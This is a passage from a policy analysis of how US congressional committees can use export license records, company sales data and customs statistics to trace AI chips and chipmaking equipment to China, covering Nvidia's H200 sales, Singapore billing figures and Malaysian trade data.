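| $20,000 | 120,000 | 21% | 28% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 14% | 19% |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | 10% | 14% |

These figures are sales estimates, not delivery counts. The $2.4 billion includes "related" chips, so the number of H200s may be lower. Any licenses BIS granted after May 11 would also reduce the share delivered. The share would be higher if AMD's part of the approvals was larger than reported, because Nvidia's part would then be smaller.

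The general conclusion doesn't depend much on the price. An H200 would have to cost less than $6,000 for Nvidia's revenue in the two quarters to cover all its reported approvals. The Reuters report is also roughly consistent with the estimate, since eight companies with 10,000 chips each would account for 80,000, and four would account for 40,000. AMD gave no delivery figure for the MI325X in its public response to the release.

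By the time the committee published the records, Nvidia had said that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China." Reuters' account of the statement includes no date or reason for the halt. The unused licenses may still allow further deliveries.

Something similar had happened with the H20. In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China in one quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025), but it sold only about $50 million worth. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call attributes the shortfall to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

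Some commentary on the November release treated approved chips as if they had been delivered. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon considers military, as AsiaOne reported. His figure probably came from the approvals, 30.9 percent of which were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Their share of the chips delivered could be much higher or lower.

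McGuire's criticism of the approvals applies whether or not the chips arrived, because if BIS should have refused to license these buyers, it made that mistake when it granted the licenses.

The label "Approved, not shipped" can cause the opposite error. It described the licenses as of May 11 but was out of date by November. A reader who took it as current would miss roughly $2.4 billion in sales.

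### The Huawei and SMIC release of 2021

Congress and Commerce had argued over the meaning of license figures before. In 2021 Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked BIS for data on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. On October 21 the committee released the answers, which covered applications from November 9, 2020, to April 20, 2021.

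BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, worth more than $61 billion, and 188 for sales to SMIC, worth more than $41 billion. It approved about 70 percent of the Huawei applications and about 90 percent of the SMIC applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The law firm Barnes Richardson noted that the figures surprised many people in the industry because the Entity List imposed a presumption of denial on most applications involving the two companies.

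BIS objected that the figures came from "an arbitrary snapshot in time" and could "mislead industry" if taken at face value. Later data cast some doubt on the first objection. From 2018 to 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). That is 67 percent, the same rate as for Huawei in the 2021 release. The match could be a coincidence, since the two sets of figures cover different companies, but the earlier period doesn't look unusual by this measure.

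Congress can't tell from the approval rates in the two releases whether BIS became stricter. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* pointed out that companies had presumably applied for items they were confident posed no national security problem. Preparing an application takes time and money, so a seller that expects a refusal may not bother, and the approval rate can be high even when the policy is strict. The H200 applications had the opposite problem, because Trump had already announced that he would allow sales and Nvidia asked for far more chips than BIS approved.

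The approval rate also depends on whether one counts applications or their dollar value. The applications approved from 2018 to 2023 were worth about $335 billion. BIS denied, revoked or returned without action another 1,293, worth $545 billion, so by value it approved only 38 percent. The applications it turned away were on average more than three times as large as those it approved. A critic and a defender of the agency could each cite an accurate percentage that supported their case.

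Neither figure measures deliveries. BIS can also revoke a license after granting it, as it did with eight Huawei-related licenses in the first half of 2024.

BIS and the committee continued to disagree in public. In February 2023 McCaul, by then the chairman, released figures for January through March 2022. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) called it "absolutely astounding" that BIS had approved so much. BIS issued its own statement about the data, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). When BIS provided the 2018–2023 data in response to another request, it published its own summary, partly to supply context.

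The 2021 figures combined many kinds of goods into a dollar amount, so the $61 billion in licenses for Huawei gave little indication of what it might receive. The records released in November 2026 instead cover two comparable AI chips and give quantities, buyers and intermediaries.

### What license records can add

License records are especially useful for studying refusals. If BIS refuses a license and the seller obeys, there is no delivery, customs filing or revenue, so the application may be the government's only record of the attempted sale. A committee can compare refused and approved applications to see which buyers, quantities or uses BIS objected to, and whether it treated similar cases alike.

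The records also show how policy changed in practice. Under the January rule, BIS will consider H200 sales to China case by case, but only the licenses show that this meant up to 150,000 chips for one corporate group. The licenses also list the buyers and intermediaries before any chips ship, so if a chip approved for Alibaba later turns up elsewhere, investigators can start with the companies on its license.

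Like the annual report to Congress, though, license records leave out smuggled chips and lawful sales that needed no license. Until the November 2026 rule, many cloud companies in Southeast Asia could buy chips without a license. If someone then moved those chips to China, there might be no license file for the original sale.

That gap is large because licensed H200 sales to China were a small part of Nvidia's business. Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for the October 2026 quarter. The committee's release doesn't cover the other 98 percent, which includes the sales to Southeast Asia that have worried Congress most.

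Congress could at least replace the delivery estimates with a count. On May 5, Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick how many H200s had been licensed for China and how many had shipped by April 30, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). A committee could ask BIS for both numbers for every license, with delivery dates and recipients. In May, BIS was already recording whether each license had led to a shipment, so it should be able to provide much of this without a new investigation.

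## Company sales records: chipmakers and makers of chipmaking equipment

License files leave out almost all of Nvidia's sales, so a committee that wants records of those sales has to ask the companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP (also called the Select Committee on China) has asked Nvidia and the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment. It published a detailed report based on the equipment makers' answers. There is no public confirmation that Nvidia supplied the customer list the committee wanted.

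### The April 2025 request to Nvidia

On April 16, 2025, the committee published a report on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and wrote to Nvidia. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, suspected that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries. They wrote that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist", according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

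*Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that lawmakers asked Nvidia for a list of customers in China and Southeast Asia that had acquired at least 500 AI chips since the start of 2020. For each customer, they wanted the names of the purchaser and end user, the types and quantities of chips, the dates, and the stated final destination. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and its contracts with Chinese organizations subject to US trade or security restrictions. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the customer list was to cover 11 countries and that Nvidia had until April 30 to respond.

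The starting date was a good choice because the list would include almost three years of sales from before the October 2022 controls. The committee could then see whether purchases by Malaysian companies jumped soon after BIS restricted sales to China.

The transaction dates matter because the export rules kept changing. According to Tom's Hardware, the committee cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had used at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, and the rest were 10,000 each of the H800, the H100 and the older A100. The H100s would be the hardest to explain as lawful purchases. Nvidia could lawfully sell each of the other models to China at some point, so a committee couldn't judge those purchases without dates.

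Nvidia responded publicly on the day of the letter. It said it followed "the government's directions to the letter" and that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries. It said the products went to "other locations, including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". That statement describes the products' first destinations. Many server makers are Taiwanese, so a chip delivered to Taiwan may be shipped onward before it reaches its end user.

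### The DeepSeek documents

Nvidia gave the House Select Committee on China records about DeepSeek. The committee (2026) described some of them in a letter that Moolenaar sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on January 28. Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. According to an internal Nvidia report, DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for its full training. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to business customers as a ready-made package.

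DeepSeek had already published the training figure in its December 2024 technical report on the model, so Nvidia's staff may have repeated it from there. The figure doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had. An H800 hour is one chip running for one hour, so 2,000 chips could have done the work in 58 days and 10,000 chips in less than 12. Nor does the figure show when DeepSeek got the chips or who sold them. Training on the H800 isn't evidence of diversion, since the chip was legal to export to China for much of 2023.

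Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek runs on chips restricted from export to China, but his source was the committee's own April 2025 report. He used Nvidia's documents mainly to argue about end users. He accepted that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company when Nvidia helped it, and that it was on no US blacklist. According to research he cited, the Chinese military later began using DeepSeek's models. He argued that if Nvidia couldn't foresee that, a seller's certification that H200s won't serve military users can't be worth much without strict enforcement. He asked Commerce for a briefing by February 13.

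The point about certifications is reasonable, but the committee learned nothing from these documents about how many chips reached China. The documents do show, as no shipping record could, that technical help of this kind reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Such help can therefore weaken the effect of the controls without anyone exporting more chips.

### Which buyers the request would miss

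A customer with 499 chips or fewer wouldn't appear on the list. That is about 62 eight-chip servers, worth around $15 million at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip. This is a small order by Nvidia's standards, but at the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 499 H800s could in principle have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 233 days. Five companies that each bought 499 chips and pooled them could have done it in 47 days without any of them appearing on the list.

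The threshold spared Nvidia from listing every university laboratory and small business in 11 countries, and let the committee concentrate on the largest buyers. But anyone who wanted to avoid attention could divide an order among several companies. The committee could have reduced this problem by also asking for the total sold to small buyers in each country. An unusually large total for one country would have been a reason to ask for names.

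Sales records selected by customer location can also miss Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, November 2026) reported on two buyers in the United States with Chinese parent companies. One was among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. A list of customers in China and Southeast Asia would omit both companies unless Nvidia traced their purchases to an end user in the region. A request based on the location of each customer's ultimate owner would include them.

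Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the end user. In its financial filings, it calls the companies that buy from it "direct customers", and these are mostly server makers, distributors and other intermediaries. Cloud companies and other businesses that buy through them are "indirect customers". In the quarter that ended on October 27, 2024, three unnamed direct customers each accounted for 12 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or roughly $12.6 billion in total. Nvidia's invoices for sales to intermediaries would identify the intermediary, but Nvidia may have to rely on that company to tell it who the final buyer is.

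The intermediary may not know the real end user either. TrendForce (2025) reported that in March 2025, Singapore's law minister described a case in which suspects had allegedly misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The suppliers shipped Dell and Supermicro servers to Singapore, and the servers, which may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, were then sent to Malaysia. If the allegation is true, Nvidia could have unknowingly given the committee a false end user.

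A list of stated destinations would be useful even with some false entries, because it would tell investigators where to check. If a company said it was installing 5,000 chips at an address in Johor, Malaysia, investigators could check whether that address had a data center with enough electricity to run them.

Nvidia also knows more about its indirect customers than its invoices show. Tim Teter, its general counsel, told House investigators on December 2, 2026, that the company had blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Nvidia also stopped sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia sent inspectors to customers in the region, telephoned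 others to check that their businesses were genuine, and then cut its list of authorized buyers.

These checks must have produced records. A committee could ask for the name of every customer Nvidia rejected or removed, the reason, and the number of chips that customer had already received. The number of chips is especially important because blocking a customer doesn't recover the chips it has already bought.

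Members of Congress still doubt that Nvidia knows its customers well enough. When Moolenaar and Mast released the transcript of Teter's interview, they said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems. Moolenaar asked Teter whether he was surprised that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than the company did, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

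### Singapore's 22 percent

Members of Congress became suspicious of Singapore because Nvidia's financial reports attributed 22 percent of the company's revenue to the country for the three months that ended on October 27, 2024, more than to China. In January 2025, before the request to Nvidia, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the figure in a letter to the White House and argued that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing requirements unless they were willing to crack down on shipments passing through to China.

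Like the later $10.1 billion figure, this one was based on where customers were billed, not where products were shipped. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its filing for that quarter, says that the company assigned revenue by the customer's billing location and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". An Nvidia spokesperson told the press the same thing, according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025), and added that many customers used Singapore entities to buy products "destined for the US and the West".

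Singapore's government then did its own checks. Minister Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's overall revenue (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The main users were large companies and the Singapore government. Multiplying the percentages by the revenue in Nvidia's filing gives dollar amounts.

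| August–October 2024 | Amount | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | $35,082 million | 100% |
| Billed to customers in Singapore | $7,697 million | 21.9% |
| Physically delivered to Singapore | Less than $351 million | Less than 1% |
| Billed to Singapore but delivered elsewhere | More than $7,346 million | More than 20.9% |

At least 95 percent of the products billed to Singapore therefore went somewhere else. Some press coverage treated the billings as deliveries. The Tom's Hardware article, for example, described the growth in Singapore billings as a "sharp rise in shipments".

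The $7.3 billion gap doesn't show that chips went to China. An American cloud company that pays its bills through a Singapore subsidiary and installs its servers in Texas would produce this kind of gap. Some of the revenue came from products other than AI chips. The technology site Wccftech points out that several makers of gaming graphics cards operate in Singapore.

But the gap doesn't prove that Nvidia's customers followed export controls either. The same total would include sales to the cloud company with servers in Texas and to a front company in Singapore that sent its servers to China through Malaysia. If 5 percent of the $7.3 billion had gone to forbidden buyers, that would be about $367 million, or some 12,000 chips at $30,000 each. The billing figures could not confirm or rule out a diversion of that size.

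Singapore's 1 percent figure may leave out chips inside servers that Dell or Supermicro sold and shipped, because Tan was describing products "sold by Nvidia". The servers in the case that Singapore's law minister described did pass through the country. Singapore also mainly checked what had entered its territory, so its checks can't establish where the remaining products went. *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2025) records the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, saying that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it would help a trading partner investigate. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reported that the Trump administration was already looking into whether DeepSeek had bought chips through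 third parties there.

To settle the question, a committee would need the delivery address and the customer's parent company for each Singapore invoice. Nvidia must have at least some of this information, since it calculated the 99 percent share for US-based customers that it reported in August 2025. But it hasn't published the invoices behind that figure.

Nvidia's accounts no longer list Singapore separately. Since the quarter that ended in October 2025, the company has reported revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which makes sales to Chinese companies easier to see. Under the old method, Nvidia attributed $11.6 billion to China, including Hong Kong, for the first nine months of fiscal 2025. Under the new method, Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year that ended in January 2026 puts the total for all of fiscal 2025 at $25.0 billion. The fourth quarter can hardly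 account for the difference of more than $13 billion, since China had brought in only $5.4 billion in the third. Companies based in China must have been buying a good deal through addresses in other countries.

These purchases may have been legal, since the total includes gaming chips and other products that need no license. But BIS's headquarters requirement applies to any advanced chips in the total, so a committee would have good reason to ask for a breakdown by product and delivery address.

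The new method still doesn't identify end users. In fiscal 2026, $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them presumably server makers. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of the data-center portion of that revenue was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 24 percent could be worth as much as $10 billion, and the filing gives no location for those customers. More recent figures are late. On December 4, 2026, Nvidia said it couldn't file its latest quarterly report on time while its board was conducting an investigation. It was the company's first missed deadline since 2006, Bot Mutiny reports, citing CNBC.

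### The inquiry into five equipment makers

The committee got much more information from the companies that make chipmaking machines. The machines matter to the AI chip controls because China needs them to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. In November 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together, these five companies have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

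The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) sets out the questions. Among other things, each company was to provide:

- its revenue from China in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024 to date, and its definition of that revenue
- the amounts that came from licensed sales, distributors, government-owned buyers, and companies on US lists
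- the part of its revenue from listed companies that came from buyers already on a list at the time of the sale
- its top 30 customers in China
- its US export license applications since January 2021, with the end users
- the number of machines it had shipped to China each year, by model, and the most advanced chips each model could make

These questions were easier to answer reliably than the ones Nvidia received, because equipment makers usually know where their machines are. The machines are few and expensive, with ASML's 2024 sales averaging about $42 million per machine, and chip factories depend on the manufacturer for maintenance. Nvidia's chips are far more numerous and can run for years in a building that no Nvidia employee has visited.

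Lam Research was slow to cooperate. In February 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi publicly criticized it for missing agreed deadlines, which they called "unacceptable", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). By October, all five companies had cooperated, according to the committee. The public criticism may have helped, but the committee didn't explain what changed. The cooperation of ASML and Tokyo Electron also shows that the committee can sometimes get sales data from foreign companies.

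The House Select Committee on the CCP published the results in October 2025 as *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Its staff combined the companies' figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, plus part of 2025, and gave each company a chance to comment on the findings about it. The staff assumed the figures were accurate. Some inconsistencies remain because the companies' fiscal years differ and Applied Materials counted listed customers differently from the others. The committee hasn't published most of the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the calculations.

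### What the companies sold to China

Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. China's share of the companies' worldwide revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

The committee called a buyer "restricted" if it or an affiliate was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury Department list that limits American investment. Only the Entity List imposes export license requirements, so a sale to a restricted company could be legal. The committee said it hadn't investigated whether anyone broke the law.

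Five restricted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every equipment maker between 2022 and 2024. They were SMIC, the memory-chip maker YMTC, and three companies that the committee links to Huawei: SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. BIS didn't put the last three on the Entity List until December 2024, and most of the sales to them came before then.

A better measure is sales to companies that were already restricted at the time. In 2024, these sales were $2.98 billion for ASML, $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $786 million for the three American companies combined. The total, about $5 billion, was 13 percent of China's spending. The other 87 percent went to buyers that weren't yet on any of the lists.

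Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to already restricted buyers fell by 56 percent, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. US licensing rules cover most such sales by the American companies but few by the other two. This contrast is the clearest sign in the data that the controls change what companies sell when they apply. It is also a sign of how much the controls leave out, because the foreign companies' sales grew by at least $2.8 billion while the American companies' fell by about $1 billion. Only part of that growth could have replaced American machines, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies but ASML's main product, the lithography machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon, has no American rival.

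The report's main text gives a 56 percent fall in the American companies' sales to buyers already restricted, but a footnote gives a 16 percent rise. The main text is probably right because its numbers are consistent. A 56 percent fall to $786 million implies sales of about $1.8 billion in 2022, and both amounts fit the shares of worldwide revenue that the committee gives, 3.4 percent in 2022 and 1.5 percent in 2024.

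The inquiry also showed that a committee can get license records from applicants when it can't get them from Commerce. One equipment maker reported 196 applications to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates from 2021 through 2024. BIS had approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and 32 were still pending. The committee didn't have details of the machines involved, so it couldn't judge whether the approvals were justified.

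### Sales to substitute companies

The committee suspected that Lam had replaced some restricted customers with new ones doing the same work. It found that Lam's sales to companies already on a US list fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion.

The second group includes the first, so the committee's comparison understates the change. Its percentages make it possible to separate the two.

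| Lam's sales to Chinese companies restricted by February 2025 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | About $1.3 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| Restricted only later | About $0.4 billion | About $3.3 billion |
| Total | $1.7 billion | $3.7 billion |

Sales to companies that the US government hadn't yet restricted thus rose by about $2.9 billion, or roughly eightfold.

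Ownership records make the committee's suspicion more plausible. Pengxinwei, a chipmaker linked to Huawei, went on the Entity List in December 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that an investment company belonging to the Shenzhen city government owned Pengxinwei and two other companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. For two more years, American companies could sell to SwaySure and Pengxinxu without the license they needed to sell to Pengxinwei.

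The committee wrote only that Lam "may have" redirected its sales, and the figures don't prove that it did. New chip factories need to buy a lot of equipment before they can open, so SwaySure and Pengxinxu might have placed large orders in 2024 whatever happened to Pengxinwei. One could test the theory by checking whether the new customers ordered the same models that the restricted ones had stopped buying. The committee asked for shipments by model but published few of those figures.

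Tokyo Electron is a weaker example. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of its Chinese revenue from companies already restricted fell from 24.6 to 21.3 percent, while the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 47.2 to 51.3 percent. But its dollar sales to the already restricted companies increased.

After BIS added SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn to its list, sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies fell slightly but stayed above their 2022 level. The data runs only through March or April 2025. The committee suggested that the companies might be adjusting temporarily, delaying sales until later in the year, or slowing them permanently. The machines are so expensive that postponing a few deliveries could produce a small fall, so a few months of data can't show which explanation is right.

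### Failed controls, narrow controls or stockpiling?

Whether a 66 percent increase in sales means the controls failed depends on what they were expected to do. The inquiry can't show whether companies broke the rules, because the committee didn't look for violations. Each company told the committee that its operations complied with export controls or that it had sufficient procedures to comply. Judging whether the controls failed to stop China from making advanced chips requires evidence about its chip output, and on that point the committee itself credited the controls with "some success".

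The figures fit better with controls that work but cover too little. The United States restricts sales to all of China only for machines that are needed solely for advanced chips. For machines that can make both advanced and older chips, it mostly restricts sales to particular companies and factories. Other Chinese buyers can legally buy those machines in any quantity.

In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports to China of three of ASML's best immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the silicon. Chinese buyers stopped ordering two of those models and moved to a less advanced one, the NXT:1980i. Orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 70 percent of all the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022.

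It is less certain how much that helped them. The committee says the NXT:1980i can make chips at the 7-nanometer level, a generation behind the 5-nanometer level, though with a significant loss of efficiency. ASML told the committee that making 3-to-5-nanometer chips with the more advanced immersion machines would also require other kinds of advanced equipment, and that even then the share of usable chips would probably be too low to make economic sense. That is a good argument against fears about 3-to-5-nanometer chips, but it doesn't cover production at 7 nanometers.

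Stockpiling could also explain part of the increase. In their first letters, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that China was stockpiling equipment, which would make sense for buyers who expected tighter rules. Some equipment makers said instead that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which let the companies ship machines that Chinese customers had ordered in 2021 and 2022.

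The committee's totals partly support the companies. They imply that the five companies' revenue outside China fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to just under $60 billion in 2024. Weak demand elsewhere would have raised China's share of revenue even if Chinese purchases hadn't grown. But it wouldn't by itself explain why Chinese demand for machines was so high. Orders from 2021 and 2022 also can't account for much of the jump in sales to SwaySure and Pengxinxu if those two customers ordered later.

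China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's sales by value in 2024 and 24 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, about what the company had forecast. A drop in Chinese purchases would be expected after either stockpiling or the delivery of a backlog. To tell which happened, the committee would need to know when customers ordered each machine and when they began using it. Old orders would point to a backlog, and machines still in storage would point to stockpiling. The committee did not ask for either date in its November 2024 letters, but equipment makers that service their machines should be able to provide both.

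## Customs statistics: following chips across borders

Nvidia may not know where a chip goes after a server maker or distributor takes delivery. Customs agencies record goods each time they cross a border, whoever owns them, and most governments publish monthly totals. Members of Congress can look up these totals without having to request them, but the figures are easy to misread.

### What a declaration contains

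An exporter files a declaration when goods leave a country, and an importer files another when they arrive elsewhere. Each form normally gives a product code, a quantity or weight, a value, the country of origin and the country of destination. The country of origin is where the goods were produced. The country of destination is the last country the exporter declares the goods are going to, which may be wrong if the exporter doesn't know about a later resale or conceals it. If a Malaysian firm buys a Taiwanese server and resells it to China, the server's origin is still Taiwan, but Taiwan's statistics count it as an export to Malaysia.

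Customs officials also see the names of the sender and receiver. Public statistics omit these names and show the declarations only as totals by product code, country and month.

The codes come from the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing almost everywhere. No six-digit code covers only AI chips, and a chip's code depends on the form in which it is shipped.

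| Form | Usual code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Bare processor | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| Board with the chip mounted on it | 8473.30, sometimes 8471.80 | Motherboards, cases and other computer parts; gaming graphics cards |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and desktop units |

Nvidia classifies its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerator boards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The site could search Taiwan's figures only by four-digit heading, so it couldn't separate AI servers from cheap notebooks. A researcher with both quantities and values can use average prices to help distinguish them, because an eight-chip server can cost hundreds of times as much as a notebook. But an average price can't identify the Nvidia model, which often determines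 whether a license is needed.

The figures also depend on honest declarations. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers containing AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). Together they were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or roughly $180,000 each, and their papers described them as "computer components" for re-export within Asia. Malaysia later intercepted another $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). If those shipments had left under the false descriptions, a search of Malaysia's server exports would have missed them.

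US customs collects declarations only for goods that enter or leave the United States, so its statistics don't cover a server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia. For such shipments, Congress has to rely on foreign governments' figures.

### Where the 3,400 percent figure came from

In their March 2026 letter to Commerce, Banks and Warren wrote that Malaysian imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, had "spiked more than 3,000 percent in a single year". They used the figure to dispute Jensen Huang's May 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion. The Senate Banking Committee letter cites Tom's Hardware for a 3,400 percent surge. *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) acknowledges that the number came from a post on X.

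The post's author, who uses the name kakashiii111, credited official Taiwanese data. Nenni (2025), in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, reproduced the text with these figures:

| Period | Reported GPU shipments, Taiwan to Malaysia | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $817 million | $68 million |
| 2023 | $1,276 million | $106 million |
| 2024 | $4,877 million | $406 million |
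| January 2025 | $1,120 million | |
| February 2025 | $627 million | |
| March 2025 | $1,960 million | |
| April 2025 | $2,740 million | |

The 3,400 percent rise in Malaysia's GPU imports was from April 2023 to April 2025. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025) gave the interval correctly, but the Tom's Hardware headline implied that the rise occurred within 2025, and the senators' letter then described it as a one-year rise.

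The percentage is also large because the starting point was small. A 3,400 percent rise to $2.74 billion implies that shipments in April 2023 were only about $78 million, below that year's monthly average. Shipments in April 2025 were about 570 percent above the 2024 monthly average, and total shipments in 2024 were 282 percent above those in 2023. Growth over one year can therefore fairly be described as several hundred percent.

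The label "GPU" is also doubtful because the post doesn't give a product code. No international code covers only GPUs, so the figure must come from a broader category or an estimate of the GPU share. Published figures for March 2025 differ considerably, though all three sources credit Taiwanese trade data. The post put GPU shipments at $1.96 billion, Tom's Hardware reported $1.87 billion for computing systems, and TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave $2.40 billion for computer systems.

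Malaysia also accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue from February to April, according to the post. That figure is unreliable if the shipments include complete servers, since their value covers memory, processors and other parts that Nvidia didn't sell.

Still, by the post's figures, more equipment went to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The senators could reasonably say that there was a public warning sign when Huang spoke. But the figures measure exports from Taiwan to Malaysia, so they can't show that any of the equipment went on to China.

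The boom also seems to have faded. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia were $2.5 billion in December 2025 and $2.71 billion in January 2026, according to the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center (2026). The January total was slightly less than the post gave for GPUs alone in April 2025, so either the earlier GPU figure was too high or shipments had since fallen.

Malaysia's imports of capital goods, a category that includes computers and other machinery, were 22.7 billion ringgit in May 2025, up 63.7 percent from a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*, 2025). In January 2026 they were 15.8 billion ringgit, down 20.7 percent from a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026).

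### Comparing both sides of a border

Mirror statistics compare what one country says it sent with what another says it received. If Taiwan records $1 billion of exports to Malaysia and Malaysia records $700 million of imports from Taiwan, the $300 million gap needs an explanation. Small gaps are normal because import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't.

Official Malaysian data allow a rough check of the X post. Malaysia's imports of all goods from Taiwan rose 40.3 percent to 60.47 billion ringgit in the first five months of 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia-Taiwan trade surges 36.8%* (2025). That is an increase of about 17.4 billion ringgit, or $3.9 billion at 4.4 ringgit to the dollar.

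The post's GPU figures imply a larger increase in a shorter time. If the $4.88 billion for 2024 had been spread evenly over the year, four months would account for $1.63 billion, and the rise to $6.45 billion in January through April 2025 would be $4.8 billion. Shipments were probably growing during 2024, so the true rise would be larger. Malaysia's recorded growth across all goods was at least $900 million less than the post's figures imply for GPUs alone, even though Malaysia's figure covered an extra month.

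Imports of other Taiwanese goods may have fallen, or the post may have overstated the GPU figures. Some equipment may also have passed through a Malaysian airport without formally entering the country. Taiwan would count such goods as exports to Malaysia if the form listed Malaysia as the destination, but Malaysia needn't count them as imports. A smuggler could use the same route. A customs official said the papers in the June 2026 seizure listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions, The Straits Times reported.

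The gap between Malaysia and China is wider. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this pattern, because the seller in Malaysia has a reason to hide the shipment and the buyer in China may not.

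Different rules about origin could also produce the gap. China normally attributes imports to their country of origin. If a Hong Kong dealer bought a server assembled in Malaysia and resold it to China, China would count an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia might count an export to Hong Kong. The same rules complicate the smuggling explanation, because a smuggled server built in Taiwan would add to the gap only if its Chinese import papers named Malaysia as the origin.

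### Other explanations for a surge or a gap

| Explanation | Effect on the figures | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Imports rise, but exports of the same goods don't | Equipment inventories and electricity use at the sites |
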